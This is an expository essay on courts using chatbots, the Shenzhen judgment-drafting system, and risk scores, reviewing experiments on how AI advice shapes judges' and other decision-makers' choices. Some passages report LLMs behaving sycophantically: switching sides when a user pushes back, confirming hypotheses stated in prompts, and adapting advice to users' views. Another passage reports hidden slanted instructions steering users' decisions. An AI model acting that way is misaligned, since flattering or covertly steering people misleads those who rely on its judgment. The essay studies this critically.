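Someone still has to choose the question, the model and the part of the answer to quote. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that consulting models therefore highlights the judicial discretion its supporters hope to reduce. Newsom replies that judges can also shop for dictionary definitions, and that disclosure makes models harder to manipulate. The comparison is fair, but in making it he concedes that the discretion remains. Pruss and Allen also object that crowdsourcing the meaning of law lacks democratic legitimacy. That objection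 would hold even if the model were perfectly accurate, and it applies equally to surveys.

Newsom published his full exchange with the models in an appendix to *Snell*, so readers can check his summary against their answers. In the main text, he wrote that both models' answers suggested the work might be landscaping, and a footnote called Bard "more equivocal". Only the appendix shows that Bard had given a definition under which the work was not landscaping. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises the use of models in *Snell* because a single confident answer hides the competing readings at issue in a dispute. But Bard had given the competing readings, and Newsom's summary left them out.

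Readers can also examine Newsom's wording. "Installing an in-ground trampoline" is neutral in tone, but it omits the retaining wall, and Bard had listed building a retaining wall as an example of landscaping. A question about digging a pit and building a wall might have drawn a firmer yes, while a question about assembling play equipment might have drawn a no.

But readers who spot a possible influence in a published prompt can't tell how large it was. Someone would have to run the alternative questions on the same model to measure it, and Google had already replaced Bard when the opinion appeared. Readers also can't see the developer's hidden instructions, or any queries that a less candid judge tried and left out. Earlier messages in a chat can affect the answer too. Newsom realised that the conversation so far might have affected Claude's answer to his first repeated question, so he later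 opened new chats.

Most importantly, printing the chatbot's answer in an appendix doesn't undo any effect it had on the judge, and parties who first learn of it from the judgment can't respond before the decision. A judge could reduce these problems by agreeing on the questions with both sides before asking them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes another safeguard, from content moderation, in which a system tries several paraphrases of a rule and refers the case to a person if the verdicts conflict. In court, conflicting answers would be a sign that the word has no single ordinary meaning.

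### Later opinions

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), three judges of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals disagreed about the use of ChatGPT. The case concerned alleged cruelty to a dog left in a car for over an hour on a 98°F (about 37°C) day. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether this would be harmful and used its output to support his view of what is common knowledge. Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the court, rejected ChatGPT as evidence of common knowledge. Judge John Howard agreed with the result but was hopeful about courts' use of AI if they could resolve concerns about security and privacy. Deahl's question extended Newsom's method from the meaning of words to matters of fact.

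Practising lawyers still discuss the method. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, published in *Colorado Lawyer* in August 2026, calls models useful but prone to error and bias. The chatbots' definitions have not changed the law on robbery. In a later appeal by a robber who had ordered people around at gunpoint without touching them, the Eleventh Circuit (2025) repeated the broad test for physical restraint and cited *Deleon* as authority.

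## Shenzhen: judges decide and the model writes the reasons

Judges in Shenzhen, a large city in southern China, decide a case first and then have a model write the reasons, whereas Judge Newsom asked chatbots about a word before he had settled on its meaning. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2024) call the Shenzhen practice arguably the first systematic use of an LLM by a court to generate judicial opinions. They suspect that it reinforces what judges already believed, including their errors and biases, but their experiment with judges produced mixed evidence for this. Zhuang Liu's earlier experiments, which involved no AI, help show what judges might lose when they stop writing their own reasons.

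### How the system works

Liu and Li describe a process in which a judge reaches a decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning to make the final judgment. For example, a judge might decide that a landlord must return a tenant's deposit. The model then drafts reasons why the landlord has no right to keep it, and the judge corrects them and signs the judgment. If the judge had decided for the landlord, the model would have drafted reasons for that decision instead.

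This is an extreme case of a loaded prompt because the prompt contains the outcome, and the model's answer will reflect it. It is unclear whether the draft changes the judge's final decision or only saves the judge time writing.

In practice, judges may also see the model's analysis before they decide. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the system analyses the facts and key issues of a case, retrieves precedents and can analyse statements in real time during a trial. A judge who reads this analysis before deciding no longer has a fully independent first view, and the model might then write the reasons for a decision it had already influenced.

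Drafting reasons is now a small part of what the system does. According to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026), the system covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, including filing, review, hearings and document preparation.

### The court's figures

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court says that judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025. That is 249 (50%) more than in 2024, and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. At about three cases per working day, judges have little time to revise each draft.

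Zheng's headline describes this as cases handled "50% faster", but the figures count cases per judge, not the time each case takes. Cases per judge can also rise because fewer judges share the work, which may have happened in the months after the system was introduced. The Chinese Academy of Engineering reports that from July to September the courts resolved 31% more civil and commercial cases, while the monthly average per judge rose by 48.5%, from 33 to 49. If both figures use the same base period, about 12% fewer judges were doing the work.

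The starting point is also unclear. The court's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, but the Academy gives an average of nearly 600 a year. A rise from 600 to 744 would be only 24%. The two sources may have counted different judges or cases.

None of these figures measures the quality of the judgments. The rate of successful appeals would be more informative, but appeal courts rely partly on the written reasons, and a model that writes better reasons for a wrong decision could make the error harder to spot.

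The court nevertheless says dozens more Chinese cities will introduce the system. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* reports that 23 intermediate and local courts in 11 provinces already use it. According to the article, the president of the Supreme People's Court has praised its "excellent results".

### What writing reasons does to a decision

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a result on paper and find that the law doesn't support it. They then change the result. A model removes this obstacle because it can produce fluent reasons for either side. Liu says in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". He thinks this might reduce judges' self-reflection.

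One can test without AI whether writing really has this effect, by changing when judges write. Zhuang Liu (2016) did so in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, with judges attending training courses in Zhejiang province. In one case, a poor man was taking his wife, whose waters had broken, to hospital on a motorcycle when he hit another man, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the rider to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Some judges gave their verdict before writing reasons, and others wrote their reasons first.

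Fourteen of the 44 judges who decided first (32%) ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote reasons first (65%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). The judges who wrote reasons first also awarded more on average, about 183,000 yuan compared with 138,000 (p = 0.027). Both groups wrote reasons, so the difference comes from the order in which they decided and wrote.

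The judges who decided first were also more confident in their decisions (69% compared with 56%). Liu suggests that they had convinced themselves that their verdicts were right. If writing a justification has this effect, reading a well-written one might too, but the experiment didn't test that.

The decide-first group worked in the same order as judges in Shenzhen, but Liu recorded their verdicts before they wrote anything, so trouble writing the reasons could not change a verdict. In Shenzhen, a judge who finds the model's draft unconvincing can still change the decision.

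Another of Liu's experiments measured bias more directly, with 145 judges. They read a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them, hit the motorcycle and fatally injured one of the men. The judges decided whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter. Half of the judges also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe. Another court would deal with the bribe separately, so it was an extra-legal factor in this case.

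Some judges decided at once, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait one minute before deciding. The table shows each group's average sentence in years.

| Procedure | No mention of a bribe | Money was a bribe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Judges who decided immediately gave the corrupt official nearly three times the sentence. Writing their reasons first removed about three quarters of that difference, and so did waiting a minute.

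The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap of 1.30 years was significant at the 1% level, but the reduction from writing reasons was significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction from waiting fell just short of that. Each group had only about 24 judges. Writing reasons also closed the gap in conviction rates, while waiting left it almost unchanged, at 14 percentage points compared with 15, but none of the differences in verdicts was statistically significant.

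Liu also tested whether writing reasons makes judges ignore everything about a defendant. In a theft case, some judges learned that the thief had recently served a prison sentence for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. These judges added about a year to the sentence whether they decided at once, wrote reasons first or waited.

If waiting a minute works as well as writing, the benefit probably comes from thinking, and a judge could let a model do the writing without losing much. Waiting a minute per case would take a judge with 744 cases a year about 12 hours. But the judges waited before they decided. A pause after the model has written its draft might help less, because the judge would be thinking with a persuasive defence of their first view on the screen.

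Research by Katz at Bar-Ilan University in Israel similarly found that judges who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer to formal legal rules and relied less on their sense of fairness. That is an improvement when a rule is clear and the judge is tempted to bend it for a sympathetic party, but less clearly so when the law deliberately leaves room for fairness.

### Legal language as a form of wording

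One of Liu's experiments bears directly on whether wording can affect judges. The judges considered a case in which kidnappers had forced a businessman to kill an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. All the judges read the same legal arguments, but some read a version that Liu had rewritten in more formal legal language, taking care not to change the substance.

Among judges who read the plainer version, 27 of 39 (69%) convicted the businessman, compared with 19 of 43 (44%) among those who read the formal version (p = 0.022). The average sentence was also shorter with the formal version, at 2.0 years rather than 3.4, but this difference was only marginally significant.

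Liu interprets this as evidence that legal language dampens emotion and makes judges more deliberate. The result shows that style almight change a verdict, but not that the judges' decisions were better, because Liu says Chinese law on the point is unsettled. Models write formal legal prose easily, so a draft could influence a judge through its style even if its arguments were no better than the judge's own. Unlike Liu's judges, however, judges in Shenzhen have usually reached a decision before they read the draft.

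### When someone else writes the reasons

The experiments above varied when judges wrote their reasons. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Zhuang Liu (2018) also studied judges who delegated the writing, as many do to their law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced their biases. This is the closest evidence from human judges for the mechanism proposed in Shenzhen.

Using a model instead of a clerk could make the effect stronger or weaker. A good clerk may tell the judge that they can't write sound reasons for the decision, which restores the check. A model that drafts whatever it is asked to draft won't do this. But a judge may read a model's draft more suspiciously than a trusted clerk's, and so deliberate more.

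Liu and Li then tested their proposal about AI in an experiment with real judges and describe the result as "mixed evidence". The claim that the Shenzhen procedure amplifies bias is therefore a reasonable hypothesis without clear experimental support. HKU Bulletin, the magazine of Liu's university, states more strongly that this line of research "has found" that AI may reinforce judicial bias.

Even if the mechanism is real, the harm it does depends on how good judges' first views are. A draft that reinforces a correct decision does no harm and may keep the judge from wrongly changing it. The danger is greatest in cases like the corrupt official's, where the judge's first reaction is strong and legally irrelevant.

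### How judges justify a biased decision

Liu and Li's (2019) experiments with Chinese judges, reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, suggest that judges can defend a biased decision without straining the law, so the bias may not show in the written reasons. They first confirmed that extra-legal factors can influence judges' decisions, and then looked at how the judges justified the results. Judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome, treated a law as applicable or not, found or denied causation and foreseeability, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

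The robbery case shows how easy this is. A judge who dislikes the corrupt official can write that chasing a motorcycle with a car was excessive (interpreting a standard), that the robbery had ended once the men fled (drawing a conclusion from the facts) and that the official should have foreseen a crash (finding foreseeability). A judge who sympathises with the official can write the opposite on all three points. Both sets of reasons would look normal, and neither would need to mention the bribe. The American judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes appeal likewise never mentioned the defendant's character.

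These findings complicate the idea that writing reasons protects against bias. Liu's earlier experiments suggest that reasons help when judges write them before deciding. Once judges have committed to an outcome, they can use their skill at writing reasons to defend it. Judges could already do this without a model, but a model could make it easier because they no longer have to find the argument themselves.

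A similar process may occur outside experiments. *The debiasing paradox*, a 2026 comparison of Chinese and American rulings on a type of investment contract, suggests that Chinese judges may anchor on an authoritative guidance document and then cite it to justify the result. This interpretation is based on published rulings, which cannot show what the judges were thinking. For the same reason, published judgments from Shenzhen would not settle whether the model reinforces bias. Researchers would need to compare the decision each judge first entered, the model's draft and the final judgment, and count how often judges change the outcome after reading the draft. If judges almost never change it, the draft is probably not serving as a check.

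### Whether a model would object

The missing check could in principle come from the model. A judge could enter a provisional decision and ask whether the law supports it. The answer is worth little if the model is sycophantic. (Drafting reasons for a given outcome, as the Shenzhen system does, is not sycophancy, because the model is only following an instruction.)

Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* provides the most relevant legal evidence. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides far more often when the prompt included the model's earlier decision and presented the opposing argument as the user's reply. A judge who tells the model "I think the claimant loses, because..." gives it a similar cue.

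*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier findings that text-grading models tend to confirm a hypothesis stated in the prompt, and that appeals to authority raise the scores they give, even when the prompt warns against such appeals. A judge's provisional ruling is likewise a hypothesis backed by authority. The paper examines graders that can use tools to gather their own evidence, and concludes that they are still prone to confirmation bias. A model that looks up the law may therefore still fail to contradict a judge who is wrong. However, none of these graders was deciding a legal case, and checking a citation is more clear-cut than many grading tasks.

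The simplest precaution is for judges to ask the model for the best reasons for each outcome before telling it which one they prefer. They can then check whether the preferred outcome is easier to defend. This brings back some of the difficulty of writing, because the judge has to explain why the other draft is wrong. It wouldn't help a judge who skips the unwelcome draft, and it doubles the reading for someone who has three cases a day.

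### Will judges keep deciding first?

Liu and Li argue that this order of work is typical and will remain stable however good AI becomes, because judges are ultimately accountable for their decisions and machines are not. Official policy supports their premise about accountability. The Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI must never decide cases in place of a judge, regardless of technological progress. In *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, Yoo (2025) reported that a judge of that court repeated that final decisions must rest with humans. Shenzhen's own guidelines of April 2026 also keep responsibility with judges.

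But accountability only determines who signs the judgment. A judge can be fully responsible for a sentence that a computer proposed first, just as a doctor is responsible for a prescription that a colleague recommended.

Chinese courts already use tools that could reverse this order, with the model recommending an outcome before the judge decides. Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, cites an official report that 91% of Chinese courts use "smart sentencing" tools. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, describe a national system that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, as well as local experiments with "robojudges" and predictive bots. They also explain that predictive AI in general uses past decisions, such as sentencing patterns, to generate recommendations. If a judge sees a recommended sentence before forming a view, the main risk becomes that the model supplies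 the judge's first view rather than defending it. The dice experiments suggest how strongly such a number could influence the judge's sentence.

Accountability may even encourage judges to let AI recommend a decision before they make their own. Sprick suggests that judges may find comfort in letting AI "share responsibility" for difficult decisions, particularly in politically sensitive cases. *The debiasing paradox* describes a comparable incentive with the guidance document. Rulings that follow it are less likely to be reversed on appeal, so following it is safe even for a judge who has done little independent analysis. If appeal courts or supervisors came to treat an AI's recommended sentence as normal, only judges who departed from it would have to explain why. This is a prediction, since neither source measures how often judges follow AI recommendations.

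The models' relative strengths could push in the same direction. Sprick reports that on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, models did remarkably well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages but much worse at citing specific articles of law or applying them accurately. By that measure, Shenzhen has the model do the part of the job it is worse at. Newer models may have closed the gap, and a model that can predict the usual sentence can't necessarily choose the right one. Still, a court that wanted to save time could easily conclude that the model should suggest the sentence and the judge should check it.

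Liu and Li's argument is most convincing where a judge has to make a value judgment that no tool is expected to make. It is weakest in routine cases with a numerical answer, which are also the easiest to automate. Even in those cases, a judge who sees a recommendation first may accept it only when it fits a view they already hold. If so, changing the order of work would not remove that view's influence.

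## Advice that matches what the decision-maker already believes

People may follow a machine's advice whatever it is, or mainly when it fits a view they already hold. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested both possibilities in three experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to human experts, and the evidence that they followed advice selectively was mixed. The experiments tested only how advice affected decisions, and the advice was a score rather than text from an LLM.

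### What each bias predicts

Suppose a judge distrusts people who claim compensation for whiplash. A model wrongly labels one claim fraudulent and another genuine, and in both cases the medical evidence shows the mistake.

| | Model wrongly says "fraudulent" (fits the judge's view) | Model wrongly says "genuine" (conflicts with it) |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Judge rejects the advice | Judge rejects the advice |
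| Automation bias | Judge follows it | Judge follows it |
| Selective adherence | Judge follows it | Judge rejects it |

Only advice that contradicts a judge's beliefs can distinguish automation bias, where the judge tends to follow it anyway, from selective adherence, where the judge tends to reject it. The advice also has to be wrong, or at least contradicted by other evidence, because an unbiased judge would follow good advice too.

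### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to act as school board members who could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a human resources officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

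The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed written evaluation, while a teacher with a higher score had the worst evaluation. Participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score counted as following the advice.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
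| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of following the algorithm with the odds of following the consultants, so 1 means no difference. The citizens treated the two alike, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less. In every group, more than three quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

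This is good evidence against a special deference to algorithms, at least in a task like this one. It is weaker evidence of how much the score influenced people, because no group decided without one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that deference may grow with experience. The classic studies of automation bias come from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable machines every day, but these participants had never seen the scoring system before.

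### The teacher with a Moroccan name

In the second experiment, some participants saw three teachers with typical Dutch surnames. For the others, the teacher with the lowest score was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The third experiment repeated this with civil servants. The analysis covered only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

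| Who followed the advice | Low-scoring teacher had a Dutch name | Low-scoring teacher had a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, advice from algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, advice from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, advice from algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, advice from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both combined | 8.3% | 5.0% |

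Citizens were more likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name (odds ratio 1.50, 95% interval 0.95 to 2.40). The interval includes 1, so the result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned in advance.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of adviser, because the difference between advisers was not significant (p = 0.147). But almost all of the gap in dismissal rates comes from the consultants' advice. With the algorithm, the percentages correspond to 22 of 189 people dismissing El Amrani and 23 of 216 dismissing a teacher with a Dutch name. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that algorithms make selective adherence worse, but very little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

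Ordinary discrimination is a simpler possible explanation for the gap. El Amrani always had the lowest score, so participants biased against Moroccan-Dutch teachers might have dismissed her whatever her score was. A version of the study in which she had the highest score, or no score, would separate discrimination from selective use of advice.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They were less likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, with an odds ratio of 0.57 (p = 0.020). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is a scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when selecting claims for checks. Officials wrongly accused families, many of foreign descent, of fraud, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government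 resigned over the scandal in mid-January 2021, and the survey began on 2 February. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody ran the experiment with civil servants before the scandal or with citizens after it. The second and third experiments differ in the participants' profession as well as the date. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss two other possible explanations. Civil servants may have had better training in avoiding discrimination, or they may have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a panel with links to their employer.

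Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was not significant. This fits the idea that the scandal had made those who did know distrust algorithms. But people who had missed the news may differ in other ways, and the comparison concerns trust in algorithms, not the treatment of El Amrani.

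### Professionals and unwelcome advice

A stereotype only roughly reflects what a particular person believes. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) looked more closely at professional judgment, in a study of 124 Dutch police officers. The officers chose where to intercept fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places. After an ATM robbery, for instance, it might recommend a spot near the motorway, where officers expect robbers to flee, or one on a road into the next town.

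Officers rated their trust in the expected recommendation at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated their trust in the unexpected one at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but that difference was not statistically significant. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice.

Selten and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought, since even the unexpected recommendations scored above the middle of the scale. Officers who chose the motorway after the system recommended it may have planned to go there anyway. Trusting advice that fits one's experience can also be sensible, because an adviser who contradicts everything an expert knows is often wrong.

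In *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their decision, they seldom changed their minds and argued that the algorithm relied too much on past records or lacked context. These objections may well be correct, and would be a sign of bias only if the caseworkers overlooked the same faults in scores they agreed with.

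### Judges sentencing a poor or an affluent defendant

The closest evidence from judges concerns risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to offend again. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence. He was either a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half the versions also included a risk assessment, identical for both men.

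Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probabilities that the judges would choose prison or jail over probation.

| | Poorer defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the affluent man's by about the same amount. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, political orientation and jurisdiction.

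Skeem and colleagues suggest that the assessment changed what poverty meant to the judges. It may have shifted their attention from blame, which hardship partly reduces, to future danger. A stereotype of poor people as likely reoffenders may then have made the same score look worse.

If so, the advice reversed the judges' leaning instead of confirming it, because without the assessment they had been more lenient towards the poorer man. Selective adherence could still explain the result if the judges already believed both that poverty excuses crime and that it predicts more crime, and the assessment brought the second belief to mind. An LLM's case summary might also bring that belief to mind by opening with the risk of reoffending, even if every sentence were accurate.

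Skeem and colleagues caution that the experiment may overestimate the effect. They chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or incarceration, and a short written description makes a defendant's poverty stand out more than it would in a full file. People also associate the offence with poverty, and the defendant's risk was moderate to high.

### Wrong advice without a stereotype

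The psychologist Helena Matute's group at the University of Deusto in Spain studies how people respond when a system makes an error they have no obvious reason to welcome. In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 laypeople read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witness statements.

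The AI's rating was wrong in the last case. Of the participants who gave their own rating first, 66% got that case right, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's rating first. Seeing the AI's rating first helped in the other two cases, where the AI was right. Of the participants who did so, 63% got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who gave their own rating first.

However, judging first gave little lasting protection. When these participants saw the AI's wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. At the same step, 34% of the group that saw the AI's rating first answered correctly, and the difference was not significant. A judge who notes a provisional sentence before reading a model's draft may therefore still be influenced by the draft.

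Only 25 of the 150 people (17%) accepted the AI's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. The school board task had no middle option, so it could have missed this kind of partial influence. In a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, seeing the wrong advice first again pulled people's own judgments towards it.

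People can also keep making an AI's errors after its advice stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants sorted images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. The AI gave good advice except on one type of image, where it was always wrong. In the third experiment, people who started with the AI got 37% of those images wrong, and still got 33% wrong after the researchers switched it off. People who started without it got 7% wrong, but this rose to 37% once the AI began advising them. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

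How strongly the errors persisted varied. In the second experiment, the error rate fell from 35% to 18% after the AI was gone, still above the 5% among people who had never used it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* similarly reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves. If this happens to judges, a model could create a belief that its later advice then appears to confirm. But sorting coloured cells is very different from weighing evidence, and no one has tested whether judges pick up a model's errors this way.

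Warnings help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute found that participants copied fewer errors when they learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they learned that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning also reduced errors, but people who received it with the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

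### Political views and advice from LLMs

The best evidence against selective adherence comes from an experiment on political decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans divided a city's spare funds among four areas, discussed the plan with GPT-3.5 and then revised it. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. The experiment therefore tests whether a slanted prompt can affect a person's decision through the model's answers, though the participants were not judges and the decision was imaginary.

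Participants moved towards the model's position even when it opposed their party's, whereas selective adherence predicts that they would have resisted. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

People who already agree with a model have little room to move, so the size of these shifts doesn't prove that people prefer opposing advice. In a separate task on obscure political topics, Republicans did not detectably shift when a conservative model discussed a conservative proposal, which Fisher and colleagues attribute to this ceiling effect. A fairer comparison would use the weight on advice, which accounts for how far each person could have moved.

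Participants who recognised the model's bias were influenced just as much, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. In a pilot experiment by Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller (2025, *The Effects of Judge’s AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot*), where participants played HR managers deciding on promotions, people who knew more about AI also relied less on biased advice. Explicitly warning people that a model is biased may reduce its influence more than leaving them to notice the bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a strong warning about a model's political bias lowered participants' ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations.

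A model can also remove the disagreement by adapting its advice to the user's view. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), LLM advisers were more sycophantic than human ones, and participants found them more trustworthy and convincing. Yet their final donations did not differ from those of people who got human advice or no advice. An adviser who adopts the user's view may leave the decision unchanged while making the user feel better about it.

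### Judges choosing among a model's answers

None of these studies of LLM advice used judges. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) gave judges an LLM, but varied their access and training, not whether its answers matched their views. The claim that judges favour LLM answers that fit their views is therefore an inference from people who weren't judges, or from judges who saw scores. Unlike an ethnic stereotype or party loyalty, a judge's provisional view of a case may also rest on a careful reading of the file. When it does, the judge is often right to reject an LLM answer that conflicts with it.

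A judge can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly, which none of the experiments with scores allowed. Suppose a model's answers favour the tenant 30% of the time and the landlord 70%, purely through random variation. A judge who favours the tenant and keeps asking until an answer supports that side has an 83% chance of getting one within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). A judge who favours the landlord would almost certainly succeed too. Each could then quote a supportive answer, even though the model had shown no sycophancy and neither judge had deferred to it. Rewording the question makes such an answer even easier to get, as the insurance disputes showed. Only the full chat history would reveal the repeated or reworded questions.

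## Risk scores in American bail and sentencing decisions

When American judges set bail or pass sentence, they see risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or offend again. Researchers have studied these scores more closely than any other machine advice in courts. The scores usually come from simple checklists rather than LLMs. Nobody writes a prompt for them, and a score stays the same however often a judge asks for it, so the studies cover only how judges use advice. In most of the studies, the advice changed a modest share of decisions. The largest change came in Kentucky, after the legislature told judges what to do with the scores.

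### What the judge receives

Since 1976, Kentucky has used an algorithm to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. A court officer answers a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, and adds up the points. Between 2011 and 2013, a total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk.

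The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American counties use, works in a similar way. It considers the defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender, and produces separate scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime.

Unlike an LLM, a risk-scoring tool doesn't read the case file, write prose or give reasons. It is only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which the AUCs of six pretrial tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect tool.

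Simple risk scores are convenient to study. Researchers can check whether a released defendant returned to court, but not whether 24 months was the right sentence. Cut-offs also let them compare how judges treat defendants who have almost the same score but different labels.

Many courts add a recommendation to the score, such as release without payment. The score only ranks defendants by risk, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the recommendation changes. A legislature that wanted more people in jail could attach harsher recommendations to the same scores.

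### A trial with hidden recommendations

Suppose a tool recommends release for everyone, in a court where judges release 90% of defendants anyway. The judges will agree with the tool 90% of the time even if they never look at it. To find out how much the tool influences them, one has to know how often they agree with recommendations they haven't seen:

influence = agreement with recommendations shown − agreement with recommendations hidden

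*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to go free, or to accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A formula turned each person's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores into a recommendation of one or the other. The judge received the scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

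The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed, recommendation hidden | Judge agreed, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 69.9% (659 of 943) | 75.5% (716 of 948) |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points for the increase. Most of the agreement therefore reflects decisions the judge would have made anyway. Even a judge who imposed cash bail at random, at the same rate as this judge, would have matched about 57% of the hidden recommendations.

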